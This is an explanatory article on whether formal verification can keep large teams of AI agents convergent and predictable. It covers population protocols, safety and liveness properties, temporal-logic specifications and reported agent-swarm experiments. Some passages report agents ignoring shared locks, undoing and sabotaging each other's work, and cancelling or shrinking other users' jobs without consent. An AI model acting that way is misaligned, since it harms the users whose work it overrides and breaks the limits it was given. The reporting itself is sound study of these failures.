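# Can formal verification keep large populations of cooperating AI agents convergent and predictable?

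## What it means for many agents to converge and be predictable

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a program (or a model of it) meets an exact statement of what it must do. Whether this can be done for a large team of AI agents is an open question. People who run such teams want the agents to converge, meaning that they end up agreeing, and to be predictable, meaning that it is known beforehand what they will agree on. An agent here is a program that reads its surroundings, chooses actions and can affect other agents. Its decisions are now usually made by a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A typical agent reads a shared codebase, edits a file and submits the change.

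The size of recent agent teams makes the question pressing. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to settle a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Both results passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a mathematical argument. That check shows that the proofs are correct, but it doesn't show whether the agents cooperated smoothly or repeatedly undid each other's work, or guarantee that the next thousand agents will finish.

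A guarantee for five agents does not, by itself, extend to five thousand. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that shared a resource on behalf of different users. Among other problems, they saw stalling as the teams grew, a fault that tests of small teams alone would miss.

### Agents that must settle on A or B

Suppose a team of agents writes data files that all of them must later read. Format A would do and so would format B, but a mixture would not. Each agent holds A, holds B, or is undecided (U). The agents meet in random ordered pairs, and only the second agent of a pair can change:

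| First agent | Second agent before | Second agent after |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | U |
| B | A | U |
| A | U | A |
| B | U | B |

An agent that meets another with a different choice drops its own, and an undecided agent adopts the choice of the first decided agent it meets. All other meetings leave both agents unchanged.

These rules form a population protocol, which in computer science is a set of rules for very simple agents that change state by meeting in pairs. Angluin, Aspnes and Eisenstat analysed them in *A Simple Population Protocol for Fast Robust Approximate Majority*, using the letters x, y and b. Later papers call this protocol the undecided state dynamics, and *Fast Convergence of k-Opinion Undecided State Dynamics in the Population Protocol Model* (2023) extends it from two options to any number k.

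Here are two runs with four agents. Both begin with agents 1 and 2 on A and agents 3 and 4 on B.

| Meeting | Run one: who meets whom | Agents 1–4 | Run two: who meets whom | Agents 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A A B B | | A A B B |
| 1 | 1 meets 3 | A A U B | 3 meets 1 | U A B B |
| 2 | 2 meets 3 | A A A B | 4 meets 1 | B A B B |
| 3 | 1 meets 4 | A A A U | 3 meets 2 | B U B B |
| 4 | 3 meets 4 | A A A A | 1 meets 2 | B B B B |

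Once all four agents hold A, or all four hold B, no meeting can change anything, because the rules act only when two agents differ. The rules can lead from the same start to either state, so they alone do not determine which one results. The runs differed in their schedule, the order in which the agents' steps occurred.

### The terms of a guarantee

A specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do. "Use a sensible format" is a loose specification. A formal specification is written in a language with exact mathematical meaning, for instance "from some step onward, all n agents hold the same format", where n is the number of agents in the population.

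Specifications contain safety and liveness properties. A safety property rules out something bad, such as an agent jumping straight from A to B. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as all agents agreeing. A safety failure happens at an identifiable step, but watching for a long time can't establish a liveness failure, because a team that has not agreed after a million meetings might still agree at the next one. For agents that write software, *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, by kirancodes, defines safety as the team producing well-formed software that meets the user's specification, and liveness as the team always reaching consensus on the final version.

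An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. In the example, "at least one agent holds A or B" is an invariant. An agent loses its format only when the first agent in a meeting holds the opposite format. The first agent keeps its own format, so no meeting can remove the last choice. If all four agents were undecided, they would stay that way forever, but the invariant shows that this can't happen if at least one agent starts with a format. This short argument works for any number of agents and any schedule.

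Agreement is harder to guarantee. Suppose there are three agents, with agent 1 holding A and agents 2 and 3 holding B. Agent 1 meets agent 2, which becomes undecided, and then agent 3 meets agent 2, which returns to B. The rules allow these two meetings to repeat forever, so the agents may never agree. kirancodes reports that a similar pattern is very common among real coding agents, in which one makes a design decision, another reverts it and makes its own, and the cycle repeats.

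Proving liveness therefore requires an assumption about the schedule, such as random pairing or fairness. De Nicola, Di Stefano and Inverso (2020), in *Multi-Agent Systems with Virtual Stigmergy*, define fairness over configurations, where a configuration is the number of agents in each state. Under fairness, any configuration that the agents could reach infinitely often eventually occurs. The endless loop above is unfair because all-A is always within reach but never occurs.

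There are three main ways to find out whether a property holds. Testing means running the system and checking what happens, for example in a thousand runs of the four agents under random schedules. Model checking automatically explores every state a model can reach. Four agents with three possible states each have 3⁴ = 81 combinations, which a computer can check instantly, but the number grows fast with the number of agents. Theorem proving builds an argument from the rules, as in the two lines about the last remaining choice, and a proof checker such as Lean can then confirm each step.

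De Nicola and colleagues used an automatic checker to test the format rules, with different letters for the options. They started with two agents favoring one option and three favoring the other, and asked whether the two could ever win. The checker found a run in which they did in five seconds. With four agents against six, it took nine seconds. A thousand random tests might well have found such a run too, but if they hadn't, we still wouldn't know whether the minority could win.

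### Agreeing, and knowing on what

Convergence means that the population reaches agreement and stays there. Some authors distinguish the moment when agents first agree from stabilisation, the moment when nothing can undo the agreement. *An Almost Tight Lower Bound for Plurality Consensus with Undecided State Dynamics* (2025) notes that the two are equivalent under the rules it studies, as one would expect when no rule applies to agents that all hold the same format.

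Predictability is separate from convergence, and means that someone can state the outcome, or a narrow range for it, before the run. A team in which agents 1 and 2 always write A and agents 3 and 4 always write B is predictable but never agrees. The format rules are the opposite case, because the agents reach agreement but no one can tell beforehand what they will agree on.

How unpredictable they are can be worked out exactly for four agents. Start with three on A and one on B, and let p be the chance that A wins. The first meeting that changes anything is equally likely to unsettle the lone B, after which A is certain to win, or one of the As, which leaves two As, one B and one U. Call A's chance from there q. Then

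p = ½(1 + q).

From two As, one B and one U, seven ordered pairs would change something. Two of them remove the B and hand A the win. Two unsettle an A, leaving one A against one B, and one turns the undecided agent to B, leaving two against two; A's chance is ½ in both cases, by symmetry. The last two turn the undecided agent to A, which is the starting position again. So

q = (2·1 + 3·½ + 2p) / 7,

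and solving the pair gives q = ¾ and p = ⅞. A three-to-one majority loses one time in eight. From two against two it is a coin toss. Somebody who needs to know that the files will be in format A gets odds from this system, and whether odds of seven to one are good enough depends on what a wrong format costs.

### Four guarantees of different strength

"We have verified that the agents agree" can mean several things, and it pays to ask which.

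A claim of convergence may mean that someone checked one population size. De Nicola and colleagues did this for a different set of rules, with four states per agent, under which a minority should never win. The checker confirmed this for two agents against three and for four against six, over runs of up to 30 steps, and the longest check took about three and a half hours. Eleven agents might behave differently, as might ten agents after step 30. They add that the results "are not sufficient to prove the correctness of the protocol".

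A guarantee for every n is a single proof that the property holds for any number of agents. The invariant about the last remaining choice is a guarantee of this kind.

Another form of convergence is agreement with probability one, which the format rules achieve when the pairs are random. Suppose an agent that holds format A goes first in a meeting with each of the others, twice if the other holds B. Everyone then holds A after at most 2(n − 1) meetings, where n is the number of agents. With four agents that is six meetings, and since each of the 12 ordered pairs is equally likely, any particular sequence of six has a chance of one in 12⁶, or about one in three million. This is a very poor estimate of the real speed, but it is enough to prove convergence. Whatever happened in earlier meetings, the next six bring agreement with at least that chance, so the chance of never agreeing is zero.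 An endless loop is still possible, just as a coin could land heads for ever, and the argument doesn't give a deadline for agreement.

Finally, a guarantee may hold approximately, for large n. Angluin and colleagues prove that from any start where at least one agent has chosen a format, the agents agree within a constant times n log n meetings "with high probability", meaning that the chance of failure shrinks towards zero as n grows. They also prove that the format with more holders at the start wins, with high probability, if its lead is large compared with √(n log n). That quantity is about 206 for 5,000 agents, or 4% of the population, but 2.8 for five agents, more than half the team. So, given a clear lead, the final format can be easier to predict in a large population than in a small one. However, the theorem describes a trend as n grows, and what it guarantees for a particular team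 depends on its constants. Angluin and colleagues warn that many of their constants are gross overestimates; their simulations from two difficult kinds of start needed fewer than 4n log n meetings on average.

These guarantees can't be ranked on a single scale, because how many population sizes a guarantee covers is separate from how certain the result is for each size. The probability-one argument, for instance, works for every population size n.

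### The case for specifications, and the doubt

kirancodes, who is a verification researcher, makes the case for specifications in terms of what a prompt leaves open. Write P for the prompt and Φ(P) for the set of all programs consistent with it. Several agents each build a part, φ₁ to φₙ, and the team succeeds only if there is a single program φ in Φ(P) that every part fits. "Export the customer data" is consistent with format A and with format B, so two agents can each do exactly what the prompt asked and still produce parts that do not work together. This happens in practice. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes planning agents at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, which were unaware of each other and implemented the same concept in different ways.

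If a specification requires format A, agents cannot diverge on the format. Some choices must stay open, since kirancodes concedes that only a full program removes all ambiguity, but a specification can define a procedure for settling them. A proof about that procedure then covers every schedule the model allows, including those no test would ever reach. kirancodes also argues that the next generation of models will not make this work unnecessary, because theorems about the limits of agreement between separate machines hold however capable the machines are.

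A proof about a system of agents applies only if the agents behave as its model assumes, and language-model agents may not. For example, programmers use locks to prevent two processes from editing a shared file at once. Each process takes the lock before editing and releases it afterwards. A proof that a locking scheme works assumes that every process takes the lock before writing. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports on agents that coordinated through a shared file with a lock. Some forgot to release the lock, and some updated the file without taking it. The proof would still be correct, but it would not apply to those agents because they broke its assumptions.

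The format example breaks just as easily. If one agent ignores the rules and always sticks with B, all-A is no longer final, because that agent will keep unsettling its neighbours, and the ⅞ above no longer holds. A model can include disobedient agents, as Angluin and colleagues' does. They show that, with high probability, most of the obedient agents still settle on the initial majority format if its lead is large enough and the number of agents that behave arbitrarily is small compared with √n (about 71 for 5,000 agents). But somebody has to know how many agents will disobey. If all of them run on the same language model and misread the same instruction in the same way, all 5,000 could disobey.

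Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8*, accepts that language-model agents hallucinate, behave probabilistically, and make errors in meaning, whereas ordinary machines make errors in form. But Meiklejohn would still adapt the existing tools of distributed systems, because engineers in that field have worked on the same coordination problems for decades. Lin's experience with this approach at Cursor was mixed. Not all the designs Cursor tried from distributed computing worked for agents, and the wording of the prompts mattered more than either the models or the harness, the ordinary code around them that passes messages and assigns tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) adds that very little is known about how agents behave in complex real settings with many other agents, and that quirks that are harmless in one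 agent might compound into outcomes nobody wanted.

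## How agent teams go wrong as they grow

Anyone writing a guarantee has to specify which failures it rules out, so they need to know which failures real agent teams run into. Most of the evidence is from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from companies that sell the models or the tools. Most experiments that compare team sizes use fewer than a hundred agents, while some companies now run thousands.

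### Collisions in shared code

The first agent teams that Lin describes at Cursor had no hierarchy. Agents claimed tasks through a shared file, whose lock some of them ignored or failed to release. Even when the locking worked, the agents spent most of their time waiting, and twenty of them got through about as much work as two or three.

Cursor then removed the locks. Any agent could read the file freely, but a write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it (optimistic concurrency control). This was simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe edits, so work continued for long periods without progress. A proof that the shared file always stays consistent would have held throughout, but it would not have ruled out this failure.

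A third design gave the agents different jobs. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers carried out the tasks without coordinating, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to go on. Hundreds of workers could then change the same code with few conflicts, and in about a week they wrote over a million lines of a web browser. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive, who wrote that the browser "kind of works". Cursor also tried an integrator agent for quality control but dropped it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved. The agents still needed a fresh start from time to time to keep them from drifting from the goal.

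Cursor did no comparison run for the browser project, but it did for a later one. It had an old and a new version of its harness write the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and the same amount of time. Lin reports that with the model Grok 4.5, the old version made 68,000 commits (saved changes) in two hours, about 70 times the pace of the new one. The old version also had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when two agents' changes to the same file clash, and the rate was still rising when Cursor paused the run. The new version had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. In the old run, a single file had 7,771 conflicts, and 1,173 agents touched it.

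In the old run, planners that were unaware of each other left the database with three separate SQL packages. Others knew about each other but kept changing the same files back and forth. Lin says such planners hold "two pictures of reality", which no merging tool can fix. In the new version, agents therefore record design decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a reference that the compiler checks. A neutral agent settles merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. Cursor made all these changes together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

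Tests of the finished program would have missed much of this. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as the planner, both the old and new versions eventually passed the entire test suite, but the old one took 64,305 lines of code and the new one took 9,908.

Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. It tested five models and three kinds of instruction, telling agents to form their own teams, fill prescribed roles, or obey a chief executive. As the swarms grew, a smaller share of their pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) made it into the game. The share dropped steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which with 80 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them.

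Newer models merged most of their changes, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by having each agent stick to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents both shared files and merged their changes. The instructions made little difference, and the games were bad in every case. A high merge rate is therefore weak evidence of cooperation, since agents can achieve one by working on separate files.

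In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents could not avoid each other because each was ordered to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents undid and sabotaged each other's work. The newer Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled when the four hours ended. No outcome could satisfy all three orders, so the fault was in the specification and a better protocol would not have helped much.

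### Agents that stall

The agents in the Cursor experiments all worked for the same company. Paliskara and colleagues compared a single coordinator serving every user with teams in which each agent serves a different user. They used 77 scenarios in four settings, up to five models, and usually 20 runs per scenario.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each give an agent a queue of jobs. All the jobs draw on one overnight budget of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the budget can't cover them all. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. A team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the corresponding figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

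Many agents never did anything. As the teams that could send messages grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios also differed by team size, which may explain some of the drop. Idleness is not a fault in itself, since the coordinator did better with one agent. Larger teams' lower scores were associated with low participation, late starts and especially tokens used on jobs that nobody finished.

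The teams seem to have lacked an agent responsible for priorities. Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead with no jobs of its own and told it to rank the jobs by value. With this lead, Claude teams of 4 and 8 beat the coordinator, but teams of 16 did not.

A related experiment had a similar result. Four agents each wanted a bug fix merged before a deadline, but there was only time for some of the fixes. Teams put only 19–49% of the pairs of fixes they merged in the right order of value, no better than a random order. Opus 5 teams reached 81% of the best feasible value, compared with 92% for the coordinator. When the agents knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead began by dropping the last item on it, the teams reached 97%. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority order but no lead. There were only five runs per scenario, but I think this is good evidence for specifications,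 because a single missing sentence accounted for most of the gap.

In the token-budget setting, agents running on the GPT and Qwen models also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The safety property "no agent cancels another user's job without consent" is easy to write down and enforce, but enforcing it might reduce the team's output.

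Agents can stall even when their interests don't compete. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave agents a very easy agreement task. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, every agent saw every proposal, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. A rule such as "everybody take the lowest" would let them agree in one round.

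Without any malicious agents, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Most failures were liveness failures, in which the groups ran out of time. They seldom settled on an invalid number. Warning the agents that some of the others might be malicious, when none were, cut the better model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The models were small, and success rose from 15.8% with Qwen3-8B to 67.4% with Qwen3-14B. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would perform. The direction of the team-size effect is more likely to hold, since Paliskara and colleagues found something similar with much stronger models.

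*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that language-model agents fail to agree even where classical theory guarantees that an algorithm can succeed. But wrapping the models in a filter from that theory restored agreement when every agent could receive messages from every other agent.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

A team can also converge easily on the wrong answer. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of runs, but groups running on the other models did so in only 17–36%, less often than if they had chosen at random.

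The format rules have the same weakness by design. If format B has a clear lead at the start, B will very probably win, even if one agent knows that the customer can only read A. That agent can't tell the others why they should choose A, and proving that the rules converge would not change this.

Teams can also fail when the right agent has the facts. Paliskara and colleagues tested 17 to 52 agents trying to get urgent patients seen in time at a fully booked clinic. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 70.2% of patients and the coordinator with 84.6%. In 80% of the cases the teams missed, some agent had every relevant fact by the end. In 57% of them, the agent handling the patient had all the facts at its last action but did not make the booking. Firmer instructions helped. The strongest set told agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on what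 other callers had told them, and finish booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, these instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

In the fourth setting, the problem was timing. Personal-assistant agents shared a food order or a booking, and one user had a special request. When the agents did place an order or booking, the request had been sent to the agent placing it in 94–99% of runs, but was in the text that agent was working from in only 47–67%. In the other runs, the agent acted before the message reached it.

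Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The agents then honoured the request in 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs, compared with 45.5% when the researchers repeated the runs without the check. "No order while messages are unread" is a safety property that ordinary code can enforce and a verifier can prove. The check removed one cause of failure, but more than a quarter of the Opus 5 runs still failed, because an agent can read a request and not honour it.

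Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same mistake. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents separately created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents managing jobs for a shared system flooded it with requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million and accepted 117. Errors average out in a large team if the agents err independently, but copies of one model given similar instructions may not err independently.

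Similarity can also help. If the 30 agents had needed to agree on a branch name, 18 of them would have chosen the same one before anyone sent a message.

### How common the failures are, and whether size causes them

The best-known attempt to classify such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which identified 14 kinds of failure in records of runs from seven frameworks for building agent teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the classification's reliability as a kappa of 0.88, where 1 means that independent labellers always agree and 0 means that they agree no more often than by chance.

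*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes three groups among the 14 kinds of failure. System design issues include agents that violate their task or role, and teams with no condition for stopping. Inter-agent misalignment covers agents that ignore each other's input, restart the conversation or wander off the task. Task verification covers missing or mistaken checks of the results. In an early version of the collection, with just over 200 records, the groups' shares were 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, in that order (*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). The collection has since grown to 1,642 records (*The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026).

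The first figure, four failures in ten, includes cases where agents disobeyed a clear instruction. Rewriting the instruction in mathematics won't make them obey it, so better specifications would prevent a smaller share of failures. The figures are also shares of the failures found in particular frameworks, so they don't measure how likely a run is to fail or how that likelihood changes with the number of agents.

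The list is also incomplete. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied teams with a shared workspace and a common orchestrator. When each agent keeps its own private information, some of the 14 failures can't arise and new ones appear. For instance, no agent may discover that another has the ability the team needs.

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four ways of organising a team, keeping the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same. They tested these across 260 configurations, six sets of tasks and models from three companies. The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's to 70.0% worse. The best result came from financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, and the worst from planning tasks in which each step depends on the ones before. When a single agent already scored above about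 45%, adding agents tended to lower the score.

The way the agents were organised also affected how errors spread. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them. When a central agent checked the results first, errors grew by a factor of 4.4.

These numbers can help someone choose a design, but they are far from a guarantee. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best way to organise the agents in 87% of cases not used to fit it. The fixed budget also puts teams at a disadvantage because each agent gets a smaller share, and a company in a hurry may be willing to accept a larger budget.

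*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents. Beyond that, each additional agent also increased the number of tokens the others used. This finding is about efficiency, and a team that uses more tokens can still converge.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Size alone does not necessarily ruin a team of agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents settled this problem about fluid flow, finding the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Along the way, a group of nearly 100 agents settled a related question in about 50 hours.

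People did some of the organising. They gave different groups different versions of the problem, and moved agents over from other problems once the related question was resolved. They also used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, and switched to a better-trained model partway through. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or about 48,000 per message, which suggests that they spent most of their effort working alone.

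Searching for a proof also tolerates failure and disagreement within a large team unusually well. One correct proof is enough, however many other agents are pursuing something incompatible, and a failed attempt wastes tokens without breaking anyone else's work. Lean can then confirm that the proof is correct. In the format example, the equivalent would be needing only one readable file from the whole team, but that task requires every file to match. So the result is strong evidence that thousands of agents can search together productively, but much weaker evidence that they can keep one shared product consistent.

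A swarm did well in Anthropic's security experiment, which was a search of the same kind. Forty-five agents with a shared forum looked for software flaws in 15 open-source projects, reviewed each other's finds, and submitted them to a separate agent for a final decision. Running on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. Independent agents, each searching its own part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw.

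The comparison overstates the swarm's advantage, because about half of the flaws it found were outside the directories the independent agents were confined to. Within those directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in cost. The methods had only 12 finds in common, so together they found more flaws than either did alone.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that the main benefit of extra agents is solving many problems sooner. On harder problems, he says, the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, though he admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. The fluid-flow proof looks like a counterexample, since few problems are harder, but an unknown share of the credit belongs to the new model the agents ran on, which OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has reported how 100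 agents running on that model would have done on the same problem.

The philosopher Toby Ord has quantified the speed argument. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that, in Ord's analysis, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to do equally well. Each agent therefore used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the four, running in parallel, could in theory finish in half the time. More generally, multiplying the number of agents by k helps about as much as giving one agent k^λ times as many tokens. For k = 10, k^λ is between 3 and 5, so λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. If this pattern held for a thousand times as many agents, which nobody has shown, they would help about as much as 27 to 125 times as many tokens.

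These are estimates of how much a team of agents gets done on average. That average can rise with every added agent even if the team deadlocks in one run out of fifty.

The failures may also fade as models improve. Mollick had expected that people would need to design organisations for agents with great care, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) he thinks he was wrong, because agents are learning to organise work themselves. Several of Anthropic's results fit this view, such as the truces Mythos 5 reached and newer models' better merging.

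*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) recounts that Cemri and colleagues took the opposite view, that better models alone would not be enough and that a team's organisation matters too. The stalled teams that Paliskara and colleagues observed ran on strong models from 2026, so the problem has not gone away yet. I think better models are making these failures rarer. That is valuable, but a falling failure rate is not enough to support a promise that a failure cannot happen.

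### Safety failures and liveness failures

For a verifier, the failures above fall into four kinds, which determine what sort of proof could rule them out. A failure's kind depends partly on how the specification is worded. Some agents can hold format A and others format B while they are still choosing, but it is a safety failure if files in both formats go into the finished product. "The agents eventually agree" is a liveness property. Berdoz and colleagues' experiment had a 50-round limit, so it can't show that a group would never have agreed. Adding a deadline, as in "the agents agree within 50 rounds", makes this a safety property, because anyone can see after round 50 whether it has failed.

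Deadlock is on the border between liveness and safety failures. It is a liveness failure because nothing good ever happens, but a checker can look for states in which no agent can move and rule them out like any other bad state. Agreement on something wrong is a safety failure only if the specification defines what would be wrong. If it requires only agreement, a team that settles on B still satisfies it.

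| Failure | In the format example | Where it occurred | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible choices | The team delivers some files in A and some in B | Three separate SQL packages in one database (Lin) | Safety |
| Deadlock or stalling | Undecided agents wait forever or never take part | Waiting for locks (Lin); agents that never act (Paliskara and colleagues); groups that run out of time (Berdoz and colleagues) | Liveness |
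| Endless reversal | One agent converts the files to A, another converts them back to B, and so on | Planners changing the same files back and forth (Lin); unsettled conflicts between three agents (Anthropic) | Liveness |
| Agreement on something wrong | Every agent settles on B, but the customer can only read A | Groups that overlook facts held by one member (Anthropic) | Safety, if the specification says what is wrong |

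## Writing a specification that parallel agents can share

Suppose two agents each write half of a program that stores school grades, without seeing each other's work. One keeps the scores in a list and the other in a dictionary, which looks up each score by student and course. Either choice would work. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) joined two such halves, and the program failed all 31 tests because each half's operations crash on the other's data structure.

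In kirancodes's model, a team succeeds only if some program in Φ(P), the set of programs the prompt allows, fits every agent's part. Here Φ(P) contained programs that use lists and programs that use dictionaries, but none that fitted both halves. Adding "store the scores in a dictionary" to the prompt would have removed the list programs. A specification makes agents converge by ruling out programs until the agents' remaining choices can't clash, so they don't need to exchange messages.

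Every choice left open adds another way to mismatch. Suppose a prompt leaves k choices open, each with two options, and n agents settle every choice by tossing a fair coin. On any one choice, the first agent can pick either option, and each of the other n − 1 agents matches it with probability ½. The chance that all n agents match on all k choices is therefore

2^(−k(n−1)).

| Open choices | 2 agents | 10 agents |
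|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 512 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 134,217,728 |

With ten agents, fixing just one of the choices makes a full match 512 times as likely.

Real agents can match more often than coin tosses would, because they can read each other's code and copies of one model share habits. For example, 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents picked the same branch name. If each of ten agents has a 90% chance of picking a dictionary, they all match about 35% of the time, compared with 0.2% for coin tosses. In a large team, habit is still a poor substitute for a specification. Even if each agent picks a dictionary 99% of the time, a thousand agents will all match only about once in 23,000 attempts. Agents with different instructions can also have opposite habits, and then they match less often than coin tosses would.

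### Lists against dictionaries

Chacón Sartori tested that last case on 51 tasks. Each task was to write a Python class, a group of functions that work on the same data. Two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote alternate functions, one told to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries. Neither saw the constructor, the code that sets up the shared data. A script then joined the halves and ran the tests. For comparison, a single agent that saw the constructor and had neither instruction wrote the whole class.

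The task descriptions came in four levels of detail, and the scores are the average share of tests passed:

| Description | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full, with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| No worked examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| No data structures or unusual cases either | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Names of functions and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

The full description raised the pair's score by about 34 points, but it also raised the score of the single agent, which had no partner to coordinate with, by about 33. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from knowing what to build. The detail may also have helped the halves fit together, since the pair's score rose from 44% of the single agent's to 66%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, showed much the same pattern.

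The pair of agents lost more points when the worked examples were removed than when the data structures were, although Chacón Sartori regarded the loss of the data structures as the critical step. Removing the examples lowered the score by 15 points with Sonnet and 24 with Haiku, while removing the data structures lowered it by 7 and 5. One likely reason is that an example shows exactly what the stored data looks like. In the grades program, the example printed the dictionary with its keys and nested entries, which a one-sentence description rarely conveys.

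Even with the fullest description, the pair scored 30 points below the single agent. Part of that gap came from hiding the constructor. In a further experiment on 50 tasks, Chacón Sartori showed the constructor to every agent and told the pair to keep it unchanged. With the fullest description, the single agent then scored 88.4% and the pair 70.8%, a gap of 17.6 points.

Chacón Sartori concludes that this remaining gap comes from working independently, not from the agents' opposed instructions. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the agents still had those instructions. The right comparison would have been a pair without them, which might have done much better. The experiments also used only two writing agents at a time, so they can't show how the gap changes as a team grows.

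The study also tested whether a third agent could repair the damage. On 53 tasks, two agents with opposed instructions wrote their halves from the names alone, and a third agent merged them. The merging agent scored 52.7% when it also had only the names and 88.9% when it had the full description, about the same as a single agent working from that description (88.3%). Adding an automatic report of the conflicts between the halves didn't help. The merging agent still scored 52.7% with only the names, and its score with the full description fell to 82.3%. It could learn from the report that one half used a list and the other a dictionary, but not which was right.

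This is good evidence that whoever merges the work needs the full specification. It is weaker evidence that a specification makes parallel agents converge, because the merging agent was free to rewrite the whole class. In effect, the experiment compared two single agents that each had a full description, and they did equally well. The scores also aren't directly comparable with those in the table, since joining the halves by script scored 0% here and 24.6% in the main experiment.

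### Turning wishes into formulas

"The agents should end up using the same format" is too loose for a computer to check. Linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing how a system changes over time, can make it exact with two symbols, F and G. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) defines F to mean that something is true in some future state ("eventually") and G to mean that it is true in all future states ("always").

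In the format example, write all-A for "every agent holds format A", and all-B likewise. Convergence is then

F G (all-A or all-B),

or "eventually, it is always the case that all agents agree". The order of the letters matters. G F (all-A or all-B) requires only that the team keeps coming back to agreement, so a team that agreed every evening and split every morning would satisfy it.

Even the F G formula lets a team switch between A and B forever, provided everything switches at once, because the team still agrees at every moment. For example, a script could convert every file and every agent from A to B in a single step one night and back again the next. The stricter formula (F G all-A) or (F G all-B) rules this out. The two formulas are equivalent under the pairwise rules, where only one agent changes at a time, but a real harness may well allow bulk changes.

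The safety wish is that the finished product never contains both formats. Write accepted-A for "the harness has accepted a file in format A", and accepted-B likewise:

G not (accepted-A and accepted-B).

A harness that rejects every file satisfies this formula. A team can satisfy the convergence formula even if it delivers a mixed product and agrees on a format only afterwards. A useful guarantee therefore needs both formulas, and probably a third that requires the team to deliver something.

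For predictability, the specification has to connect the outcome to something known before the run, such as the initial majority. Let a and b be the numbers of agents that start with A and B:

if a > b, then F G all-A; if b > a, then F G all-B.

If a = b, this formula requires nothing, not even agreement, so someone has to add a rule for ties.

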